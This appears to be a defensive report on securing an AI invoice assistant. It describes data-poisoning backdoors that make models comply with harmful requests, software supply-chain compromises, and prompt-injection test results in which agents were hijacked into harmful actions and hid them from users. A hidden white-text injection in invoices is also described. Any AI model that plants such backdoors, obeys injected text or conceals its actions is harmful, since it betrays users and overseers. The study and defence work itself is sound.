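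Scanning deals with the program code that some model formats can carry. A company can avoid much of that problem by choosing a format that stores only numbers, such as safetensors, but those numbers may still encode a backdoor. Vassilev and colleagues write that poisoned weights require new approaches. They mention two proposals, one to find the backdoor among the model's internal features using interpretability methods and one to spot triggers as they arrive in the input. Their account of generative AI gives no detection rates for either, or for scanners of model files. A buyer should ask any vendor of such a tool for its results on backdoors that the vendor did not plant itself.

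Their last recommendation is to treat the model as an untrusted component, which the permissions and payment checks already described do. Of the protections listed, only these still work when the company doesn't know that anything is wrong with its model.

### How few poisoned documents are enough

Earlier research on data poisoning usually assumed that an attacker controls a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. This would make large models safer, because 0.1% of a huge dataset is more text than most attackers could plant. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*.

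The researchers trained models of four sizes from scratch, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, each on an amount of text suited to its size. They also trained some of the smaller models on half or double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text and repeated every combination three times, which made 72 models. The backdoor was harmless and was meant to make a model write gibberish after a trigger phrase but behave normally otherwise. The researchers measured success by how much the trigger raised the output's perplexity, a measure of unpredictability. An increase of more than 50 indicated visible damage.

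The attack failed with 100 documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, with increases above 200 by the end of training, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the largest model's training data. Under the older assumption that an attacker must control 0.1% of the training data, the attack would have needed 260 million tokens.

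The researchers found the same pattern in two other settings. They continued training an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta, to comply with harmful requests when the trigger was present. The number of poisoned examples determined the result, and increasing the clean fine-tuning data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. Fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo through its public service gave similar results.

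Testing can miss a backdoor. The fine-tuned models refused harmful requests when the researchers used a phrase similar to the trigger, and they did about as well as unpoisoned models on standard benchmarks. A company could test its invoice model on thousands of documents, including some with odd wording, and see nothing unusual unless one contained the exact trigger.

Gibberish and a change of language are simple behaviours, and the researchers leave open whether a more complicated one, such as an agent's misuse of a tool, needs more poisoned examples. They did not test whether backdoors planted in pre-training survive the later training that turns a model into a chat assistant, and they call earlier findings on this inconclusive. Further training on clean data slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor, but the speed depended on how the researchers had mixed in the poisoned examples,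 for reasons they could not explain.

A steel supplier that bills every week would have about 100 documents in a two-year archive used to fine-tune the invoice assistant. Souly and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which 100 poisoned fine-tuning examples were enough to make a model treat chosen words as negative. In their own fine-tuning tests, however, the attacker could write both the request and the answer the model learned to give. A supplier writes only the invoice, and the answer comes from the company's payment records, so a fraudster would also have to get clerks to record the wrong thing repeatedly. The company can keep this protection by taking the answers from its own ledger and leaving out disputed invoices.

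### Screening data for poison

Vassilev and colleagues warn that finding poisoned documents in a large corpus may be very difficult. The finding that a small number of them can be enough for an attack makes this harder. If a filter removes nine poisoned documents in ten, an attacker who needs 250 to get through can plant 2,500, which would still be less than 0.002% of the training text for the largest model in the study. The extra work might deter someone who has to create each page by hand, but not someone who can generate them automatically.

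Attackers seem able to get enough text into training data. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of the tokens in Wikipedia, enough to poison 0.27% of one widely used training dataset. That is more than a thousand times the share that was enough to poison their largest models.

Filtering can also fail because the training data may contain no example of the unwanted behaviour. In a 2025 experiment that the same paper describes, Bouaziz and colleagues got a model to learn responses to particular prompts even though those responses never appeared in the training data. This result alone shows that screening the data cannot rule out a backdoor, so developers also need to examine the finished model.

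Defenders have one advantage against data poisoning that they lack against prompt injection. An attacker can revise an injected email after seeing how an assistant's defences work, but someone who poisons a dataset has to choose the documents before training starts. Souly and colleagues point out that the defender can study the dataset and the model after that choice is fixed. This mainly helps the developer, who holds the data. The kitchen-equipment company has only the weights, so the most it can do about the training set is ask what screening the developer did.

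### LiteLLM, March 2026

LiteLLM is an open-source library that lets an application switch between models from different providers. Because the application's requests pass through LiteLLM, the library often holds the keys to several paid services. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *TeamPCP Expands Supply Chain Campaign With LiteLLM PyPI Compromise*, LiteLLM had more than 95 million downloads a month when a criminal group called TeamPCP published two malicious versions on 24 March 2026. They appeared on PyPI, the main public site for Python packages, and collected cloud credentials, database passwords and other secrets. The second version ran whenever any Python program started on a machine where it was installed, even if that program didn't use LiteLLM.

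PyPI quarantined the compromised LiteLLM versions after about 40 minutes, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026). LiteLLM's 95 million monthly downloads average about 88,000 every 40 minutes, though many of those would have been for other versions. eSecurity Planet's *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* reports that the attack may have exposed the credentials of more than 2,500 organisations, and that researchers' estimates vary considerably. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks* (2026) credits the first alarm to Callum McMahon, a research scientist at FutureSearch, rather than to a scanner. He noticed the attack because the malware caused havoc on his own computer.

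LiteLLM's build system ran a recommended check, and the attackers apparently got in through it. The check was Trivy, a tool from Aqua that scans software for known vulnerabilities. TeamPCP had compromised Trivy five days earlier. According to JFrog's *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim*, the build system automatically downloaded the newest version of Trivy, without a pinned version or a checksum (a hash used to verify a download). The malicious scanner copied the build system's credentials, and the attackers used them to publish their own versions of LiteLLM.

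Pinning Trivy to a version with a known hash would have kept the malicious release out of the build. Customers could have protected themselves the same way. LiteLLM reports that its official Docker image, a packaged copy of the program with everything it needs, was unaffected because it pins its dependencies. People who installed LiteLLM without specifying a version could get the malicious one. So could people who had never heard of LiteLLM, because agent frameworks and connectors install it as a component. A complete inventory would not have prevented that installation, but it would have let a company find it within minutes.

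Comparing the package with its public source code would also have revealed the malicious code, because the attackers uploaded directly to PyPI and the project found no malicious code in its main repository. Afterwards, LiteLLM compared its published releases from 1.78.0 to 1.82.6 with their source code and published a hash for each. LiteLLM's *Security Townhall Updates* adds that an outside firm, Veria Labs, reviewed the last 20 versions and that neither review found signs of tampering. Few customers would do this comparison themselves, though a company could pay a service to do it.

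The attack on Trivy resulted from how Aqua replaced its credentials after an earlier breach. According to Help Net Security, Aqua replaced them over several days instead of all at once. Someone who still had a working credential could have used it to copy the new ones.

### Valid provenance on malicious packages, May 2026

In May 2026 the same group spread a worm through packages from several projects. It hit Mistral AI, a French model developer, and Guardrails AI, which makes software for checking model outputs. It also hit TanStack, a set of libraries for building websites. The Hacker News' *Mini Shai-Hulud Worm Compromises TanStack, Mistral AI, Guardrails AI & More Packages* (2026) reports 84 malicious versions across 42 TanStack packages.

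TanStack used one of the stronger forms of the signature check. Its packages carried provenance attestations under SLSA, a scheme for recording how software was built. Each attestation is a signed statement that a package came from a certain project's source and build system, and TanStack's were at Level 3, the highest level for builds. The attackers got inside TanStack's release process on GitHub and published through it, so the malicious versions had valid attestations too. TanStack said nobody had stolen its publishing tokens. A researcher at the security company StepSecurity called the malware the first documented worm on npm, the main site for JavaScript packages, to produce malicious packages with valid attestations.

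A customer who verified the attestation would have correctly learned that the package came from TanStack's build system. Checking provenance would have worked against the March attack on LiteLLM, which bypassed the build system, but it could not work against an attack from inside it. Customers who had pinned earlier versions would have been safe until they updated. Waiting several days before adopting any new release would also have helped, but only because several security companies found the problem first.

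Network restrictions would have helped less than usual. The malware sent its stolen data through a privacy-focused messaging service that companies are unlikely to block, with GitHub as a fallback. A default-deny rule would block the messaging service, but many developers' machines need access to GitHub.

### Skills that turned malicious and a second LiteLLM attack

Agents can also load skills, which are packages of instructions and code for a particular kind of task. In August 2026, TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reported the security company Zenity's finding that attackers had cloned existing skills and later added code that steals credentials. One family reached 1.7 million downloads. MITRE calls this tactic a rug pull, and the useful check is to review a skill again whenever its contents change. Pinning the skill's hash would force that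 review, because a changed skill would fail to load until somebody approved it.

LiteLLM was compromised again in October. *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that attackers used stolen access tokens for GitHub's command-line tool to push and approve malicious packages, which appeared on PyPI and Docker. After March, the project had isolated its build environments, separated its release steps and begun to sign its Docker images. An approval step adds little protection if attackers can use stolen tokens to approve their own submissions. If the malicious images went through the normal release process, they would also have carried the project's signature.

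The Docker image was the safe way to install LiteLLM in March, but in October it was safe only for customers who had pinned it to an earlier release. The project already recommended that customers verify signatures with a key taken from a point in its code history that nobody can later alter. This protects against a substituted key, but not against an intruder who can get the project to sign a bad release.

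Pinning a version with a hash would have kept out each malicious release in these four cases, as long as the company did not update during the attack. Pinning takes little effort, but somebody at the kitchen-equipment company then has to decide when to update, weighing the risk of a bad update against that of running old software with known flaws. Business Standard's *Hackers target AI supply chains as stolen tokens fuel new cyber threat* cites the security company Kaspersky, which detected 19,484 malicious open-source packages in 2025, 37% more than in 2024. For most updates, a delay of a week or so seems a sensible compromise, with a faster route for urgent security fixes.

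### After a bad component has run

Removing a malicious package does not secure the credentials it has already copied. Business Standard quotes a warning from the security company CloudSEK that these "remain usable for weeks or months" unless the owner replaces them. The article also describes "token jacking", in which criminals use stolen keys to resell access to AI services. Palo Alto Networks, another security company, found cases where victims lost millions of dollars in charges before discovering it.

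The May worm could also survive removal of the package that installed it. The Hacker News reports that it added itself to Claude Code and the editor VS Code, so it ran again whenever a developer opened either one. For the LiteLLM malware, researchers at the software company Sonatype, quoted by Help Net Security, advised that rebuilding the affected machines from a known clean state may be the safest course.

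These steps belong in the incident plan in GV-6.2-003, but NIST does not list them. A plan for the invoice assistant would need a record of every credential that each component can read, which an ordinary inventory does not include. It would also name the person who can cancel all of them at once, since Aqua's gradual replacement of its credentials apparently allowed the attackers to strike again. That person would cancel the accounting connector's login first, then the keys for email, storage and any hosted models.

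The assistant would be unavailable while the engineers rebuilt its server. For such outages, NIST suggests in GV-6.2-006 that organizations test fallbacks, which may include manual processing. The clerks would have to enter the day's invoices by hand, so the company should check before an attack that they still know how to do this.

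## How the mitigations are tested and what incident records show

NIST's Generative AI Profile (AI 600-1) tells organisations to test their systems against prompt injection but leaves them to decide almost everything about how to do so. Action MS-2.7-007 calls for red-teaming, in which testers act as attackers and try methods such as prompt injection and data poisoning. MS-2.7-009 calls for regular checks that security measures still work, and MS-4.2-001 calls for adversarial tests at regular intervals.

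NIST sets no pass mark or test suite for these actions. It also doesn't specify how much time, how much knowledge or how many attempts testers should allow the attacker. An engineer at the kitchen-equipment company could put an injected sentence into five invoices, watch the assistant ignore all five and record MS-2.7-007 as done. Another company could hire specialists for a month, find that the assistant followed the injected sentence in the 900th invoice, and also record the action as done. An auditor could confirm that both tests took place but could not tell from NIST's wording whether either result was acceptable.

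A weak test can be worse than no test if it reassures people. Vassilev and colleagues, also writing for NIST, warn that new defences often look strong at first, then fail against attacks their designers did not foresee.

### Fixed tests, adaptive tests and field evidence

A fixed test runs the same set of attacks against every system. It is easy to repeat, so the company could run the same 200 invoices before and after a model update to see whether the assistant had got worse. But the test becomes less informative as developers train new models to resist its attacks.

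An adaptive test, like the one Nasr and colleagues ran, is closer to what a determined criminal would do, but its result depends on the testers' skill and patience. A low attack success rate may only mean that they gave up early.

Field evidence comes from systems in ordinary use and includes incident reports, vulnerability databases and scans of public web pages. Unlike laboratory tests, it can show how often people attempt attacks, but it covers only what somebody noticed and recorded.

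A company needs more than one of these because its expected loss has several parts:

expected yearly loss = attempts per year × success rate × average loss per success

If the accounts department received 200 malicious invoices a year, the assistant followed the instructions in 1% of them, and each success cost €4,000, the expected annual loss would be €8,000. Fixed and adaptive tests estimate the success rate, but only field evidence can establish the number of attempts. The loss per success depends mainly on what the assistant is allowed to do.

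### The agent hijacking evaluation of January 2025

In *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, CAISI, the NIST centre that evaluates models, showed that fixed and adaptive tests of the same model can give very different results. The experiments used AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office tasks that later served to test CaMeL. The agent ran on the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the models most resistant to these attacks.

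CAISI counted the agent as hijacked if it completed the malicious task hidden in its data. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time.

CAISI and red-teamers from the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for this particular model. They used a random selection of user tasks from AgentDojo's simulated workspace, one of its four environments. They measured the results on tasks they had set aside, so they could not tune the attacks to the test tasks. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the travel, Slack and banking environments, so an attacker may not need to know much about the system a company runs.

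Both tests used the same model, but hijacking was about seven times as common in the second, where the attackers had studied the model. A buyer who had seen only the first result would have underestimated the risk from such attackers.

CAISI also found that an average success rate can hide important differences between tasks. It looked at five malicious tasks, ranging from sending a harmless email to a stranger to copying the user's five largest files, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom. The average success rate was 57%, but the rates for individual tasks varied widely. Running a malicious script was easy to bring about and very damaging. Stealing large amounts of data succeeded less often, but CAISI argued that it was still worth defending against because of its consequences. Tests of the invoice assistant should likewise report wrong due dates and wrong payments separately.

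### A public competition with 272,000 attempts

The CAISI results describe a model that is now two years old. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger adaptive test of 13 newer models, including the Claude 4.5 and GPT-5 families. Gray Swan ran the test as a competition with $40,000 in prizes, and 464 people made about 272,000 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded.

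The researchers built 41 scenarios in which an agent used tools, wrote code or operated a computer through its screen. Participants controlled one piece of outside content, such as an email. To succeed, they had to make the agent take a specified harmful action and, in nearly all scenarios, leave no sign of it in its final reply to the user. In one scenario, they had to make the agent mark an email about a contract deadline as read and omit it from its summary, so the user would miss the deadline.

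Participants succeeded against every model, with success rates per attempt ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates are not directly comparable to CAISI's 81%. CAISI reported the success rate of the best finished attack, while the competition counted every attempt, including participants' unrefined early ones.

The competition's own data give several answers to how safe Opus 4.5 was:

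| Measure for Claude Opus 4.5 | Result |
|---|---|
| Share of all attempts that succeeded | 0.5% |
| Share of scenarios in which somebody succeeded | 35% (13 of 37) |
| Share of 2,679 attacks, each successful against some model, that worked when rerun on it | 2.5% |

A company expecting a few crude attacks would care most about the first row, and one with a patient enemy about the second.

The concealment rule also lowers the headline rates. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but only around half of those also passed the check on its reply. For an assistant that can send money, the remaining cases are failures too, though a clerk who read the reply might catch the payment in time.

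Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on how easily an attacker can hijack an agent in a single turn, because participants could read the conversation before writing their attack and knew which action to aim for. An outsider emailing an invoice would not have these advantages. The description is reasonable for this threat model, but an attacker could do better over several exchanges, which the competition did not allow. The sponsors included developers whose models were being tested, and some of their staff co-wrote the paper. Participants saw only anonymised model names, which at least prevented them from singling out a rival's product.

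CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* draws two lessons for buyers: attack success rates differed sharply between models, and more capable models were not uniformly safer. Dziemian and colleagues compared attack success rates with scores on a difficult science test. The correlation was weak (−0.31) and, with only 13 models, could easily be chance. The developer's training methods seemed to matter more than capability.

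To keep the test from becoming outdated, Gray Swan planned to repeat the competition with new scenarios and current models. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the developer Reflection, lists further rounds through August 2026 and describes a three-week public bug bounty against agents in their production software. Because the scenarios change, a fall in the attack success rate between rounds could come from harder scenarios as well as better models. Rerunning a set of old attacks alongside the new ones would help distinguish these causes.

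### How retries add up

Suppose one injected invoice has a 1% chance of success and every attempt is independent of the others. The chance that all 100 attempts fail is 0.99 multiplied by itself 100 times, or about 37%. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 99% | Almost certain |
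| 1% | 10% | 63% | Almost certain |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

If a mitigation cuts the success rate per attempt to a tenth, the attacker needs about ten times as many attempts for the same chance of success. This helps mainly when each attempt takes the attacker some effort or money.

In practice, repeated attack attempts are rarely independent. When CAISI ran each of its five malicious tasks 25 times, the average success rate rose from 57% for a single attempt to 80% across all 25. If each attempt had independently had a 57% chance of success, the rate after 25 attempts would have been practically 100%. An 80% average would result if, for example, four of the tasks eventually succeeded and the fifth never did.

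Opus 4.5's results on Gray Swan's benchmark flatten in the same way. If attempts were independent, the 4.7% success rate for one attempt would imply 38% after 10 attempts and 99% after 100. The measured rate was close to this after 10 attempts (33.6%) but much lower after 100 (63%).

The likely reason is that attack texts differ greatly in quality. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks against the same models, many failed, but at least half worked again on the Claude and GPT models. So a good text seems to have a high chance of working each time, while most texts have almost none.

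An attacker's chance of success over repeated attempts can depend heavily on whether the injected text varies. Suppose 2% of texts work half the time and the rest never work, for an average success rate of 1% per attempt. An attacker who sends one text 100 times has only about a 2% chance of succeeding at least once, because that text probably never works. An attacker who sends 100 different texts has a 63% chance. If a test report gives only the number of attempts, readers can't tell which case it describes.

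Dependence between attempts can also help the attacker. People learn from their failures, so later attempts may be better than earlier ones. In the competition, successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts for all models, but for a few models they rose faster for a while, possibly because participants had found a good approach and reused it. An attacker may also practise elsewhere. The invoice assistant runs on an open-weight model, so a criminal could download the model and test thousands of invoices in private, and the first one the company receives might already work.

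Attacks developed on one model can also work against another. Those that had beaten Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time against the other models, while those that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest, never worked against Opus 4.5. A weak model is therefore exposed to attacks developed on nearly any model, and choosing a more robust one protects a company from most attacks developed on weaker models.

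At a 1% success rate, a criminal who emails one invoice to each of 1,000 companies succeeds about ten times on average, whether or not the attempts are independent.

### OWASP's incident data

Tests cannot measure how many such emails people send. For the 2026 edition of its list for language-model applications, OWASP tried for the first time to compare experts' opinions with incident records. According to ReversingLabs, a software security company, the project collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms caused by AI. It then built classifiers to sort the incidents, of which 6,639 (86%) contained enough detail to be sorted.

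The practitioners' vote counted for 75% of the final ranking and the incident data for 25%. The project's leaders explained that one unusual year of data should not override the judgment of hundreds of practitioners, but that a 25% weight was enough to move an entry when the vote and the data disagreed widely.

Practitioners voted prompt injection the top risk, but it would not have made the top ten on incident data alone, Infosecurity Magazine reports. Misinformation ranked low in the vote but high in the incident records. This is a useful correction for the accounts department, which has to worry about invoices the assistant misreads as well as malicious ones.

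The published weights are not enough to reproduce the result. If OWASP had averaged ranks, prompt injection would have scored at least 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5, and a risk that came second on both measures would have beaten it with a score of 2. OWASP presumably combined some other kind of score, in which a large lead in the vote counted for more.

Each of the 6,639 vulnerability database records describes a flaw that somebody, often a researcher, found and that may never have been used against a victim, so the total is not a count of attacks. The data are better evidence of where software breaks than of what criminals do.

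### Why so few recorded incidents are prompt injections

OWASP attributes the low count to security teams, which work hard to defend against prompt injection, so fewer clean cases reach a public database. On this explanation, the count understates the risk.

Good defences may partly explain the low count, since filters and trained models do stop crude attacks. But the same argument could be used to dismiss a low count for any risk that people worry about, and some evidence goes against it. Teams also work hard to prevent the disclosure of sensitive information, which ranks second in the list, yet the vote and the records roughly agree on that risk. Steve Wilson, who co-chairs the OWASP project, told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving their injection techniques faster than models are learning to detect them. If he is right, good defences are a weak explanation for the lack of incidents,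 unless the protection comes mostly from limits outside the model.

Under-reporting is another possible cause. Anyone can download and study a malicious software package in a public registry, as happened with LiteLLM, but a malicious invoice sits in one company's mailbox. The company may never notice it, particularly if the assistant's reply gives nothing away, and a company that does notice may quietly correct the payment. It has no obvious reason to report the incident to a vulnerability database, which records flaws in products. Nobody has measured how many cases go unreported this way, so the effect could be large or small.

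The best-supported explanation is that people classify incidents by their consequences. For *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026) collected 295 security advisories, the notices GitHub publishes about flaws in open-source packages, that mentioned language models or related software and dated from January 2025 to January 2026. Two researchers independently read a random sample of 100 and assigned each to one or more of OWASP's 2025 categories. They agreed closely before settling their differences.

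| OWASP 2025 category | Advisories out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Supply chain | 44 |
| Excessive agency | 20 |
| Prompt injection | 18 |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 17 |
| Unbounded consumption | 17 |
| Improper output handling | 12 |
| Data and model poisoning | 7 |
| Vector and embedding weaknesses | 1 |

The counts add up to more than 100 because 37 advisories had several labels. Prompt injection ranked third, well above the cutoff for the top ten.

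The advisories' official labels come from the CWE catalogue of software flaws, and the most common were familiar flaws such as code injection, command injection and the unsafe loading of data. GitHub's advisory format has no field to show that a language model was involved. In one advisory, an attacker's text influenced the values that a model passed to a tool, and the tool ran them as a command. The command injection label is correct, but anyone who uses the labels to count prompt injections will miss this case.

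Of the 18 prompt-injection advisories, 10 also involved improper output handling, 10 involved excessive agency and 7 involved both, so 13 had at least one of those other labels. If a classifier had to choose one category for each advisory and preferred the consequence over the injection, the prompt-injection count could have fallen from 18 to 5 or fewer.

This does not prove that OWASP's classifiers made that choice. Shifat and colleagues looked only at open-source packages, while OWASP's data also included a database of AI harms, in which wrong answers are likely to be common and hidden instructions rare. That difference could explain some of the gap. But the study shows that prompt injection can have a low count and still play a part in many recorded flaws.

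The 44 supply-chain labels also need careful interpretation, because a flaw in an open-source package is a supply-chain problem for everyone who installs it, even if the maintainer made an honest mistake. The most frequent flaw under this label was ordinary command injection. The count is a good reason to keep an inventory of packages, but it does not show how often someone deliberately plants a malicious one.

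Programmers have tried to prevent command injection for decades, yet it still ranks near the top of the advisories. This also weakens the idea that effort keeps counts low.

### Injected instructions on public web pages

Some attackers leave their instructions on public web pages, where they can be searched for. In April 2026 Google reported on a search of Common Crawl, an archive that takes a monthly snapshot of two to three billion web pages. Google looked for phrases typical of prompt injection, used its Gemini model to judge whether each passage was out of place on its page, and had people check the results. Early searches mostly turned up articles and research papers about prompt injection.

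Most of the real cases were pranks, advice to AI systems on how to summarise a page, or attempts to promote a business or keep AI systems away. A few were malicious, including requests for data and commands to delete the files on a user's computer. These were crude, and Google judged that the destructive one it examined was unlikely to work. It did not find much use of the advanced methods that researchers had published in 2025.

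Google also repeated the search on several snapshots and found 32% more malicious cases in February 2026 than in November 2025. It gave no absolute numbers, so the increase could be a few cases or thousands. The search left out most social media and pages behind a login.

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) gives the counts that Google did not. They and a colleague searched 1.2 billion addresses in the October 2025 archive for nearly 4,000 phrases and checked every match. They confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000, and those pages belonged to only 285 hosts. The search phrases were in English and fairly explicit, so the true number is higher.

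Site owners had written about 80% of these injections, and most were hidden from human visitors. When the researchers added results from two other search services, 54 templates accounted for 95% of the 15,387 cases. The most common was an instruction for the model to produce random numbers. Many others were meant to protect a site's content or to expose visiting bots. Few of the people who wrote them were trying to steal anything, but an instruction to end the task or produce nonsense would still disrupt an assistant that read it.

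To test whether the injections worked, Khodayari and colleagues asked 13 models to summarise pages containing 100 of them, with each page in four formats. Models that received only the plain text followed the injected instruction in 3.9% of runs, and the rate for small models was 8%. When the page's HTML code was included, the overall rate fell to 1.1%, perhaps because the code showed that the text was hidden. Part of this drop is misleading, because the HTML versions were so long that models failed to produce a usable answer in about a fifth of runs. In six cases, a model pointed out the injection and followed it anyway.

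The comparison of formats is useful to the accounts department because software that extracts plain text from a PDF may discard the text's colour. The assistant then reads a sentence in white letters on a white background as an ordinary line of the invoice. Keeping the text's size and colour, or comparing the extracted text with what a person would see on the page, could help reveal the hidden sentence.

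The two web studies provide little evidence about how common injection is in email. The author of a web page cannot know which tools a visiting AI system has, whereas someone who emails an accounts department knows that it pays invoices. A low rate on the web therefore does not imply a low rate in email. The studies also recorded attempts on public pages, not losses. They do suggest that an assistant that browses the web will occasionally encounter an injected instruction, usually a clumsy one.

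### Whether adopting a framework reduces incidents

No published study appears to compare organisations that follow one of these frameworks with similar organisations that do not. CAISI compared attacks, Dziemian and colleagues compared models, and OWASP counted incidents without relating them to what the affected organisations had adopted. In a January request for information in the Federal Register (2026), NIST noted that organisations had begun to use measures such as least privilege for their agents. NIST also asked how to secure agents, which suggests that it lacked good data on what worked.

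Such a study would be hard to do well. Companies that adopt a voluntary framework probably have larger security teams, so they might have fewer incidents anyway. They may also keep better logs and so find more incidents, which would make the framework look harmful. And two companies can both say they follow the AI RMF when one has restricted its assistant's permissions and the other has formally accepted the risk.

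Studying rare incidents also requires a large sample. If 2% of companies without a framework had a serious incident each year and 1% of companies with one did, researchers would need about 2,300 companies in each group, all reporting honestly, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

Testing the systems directly would be more practical. Researchers could run the same adaptive attacks against assistants at companies that have adopted the framework and companies that have not, then count the harmful actions that succeed. If the rates were 20% and 10%, about 200 companies in each group would be enough to detect the difference. It would be better to test each company before and after adoption, with some companies adopting later than others, so that improvements in the models themselves would not be mistaken for effects of the framework.

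The kitchen-equipment company could run a small version on a copy of its accounting system. It would process the same test invoices before and after a change, some clean and some containing instructions that a tester had varied. It would then count the wrong payments that reached the approval screen and the honest invoices the assistant refused. The company would have to choose the number of attempts and the acceptable result in advance, since NIST specifies neither.
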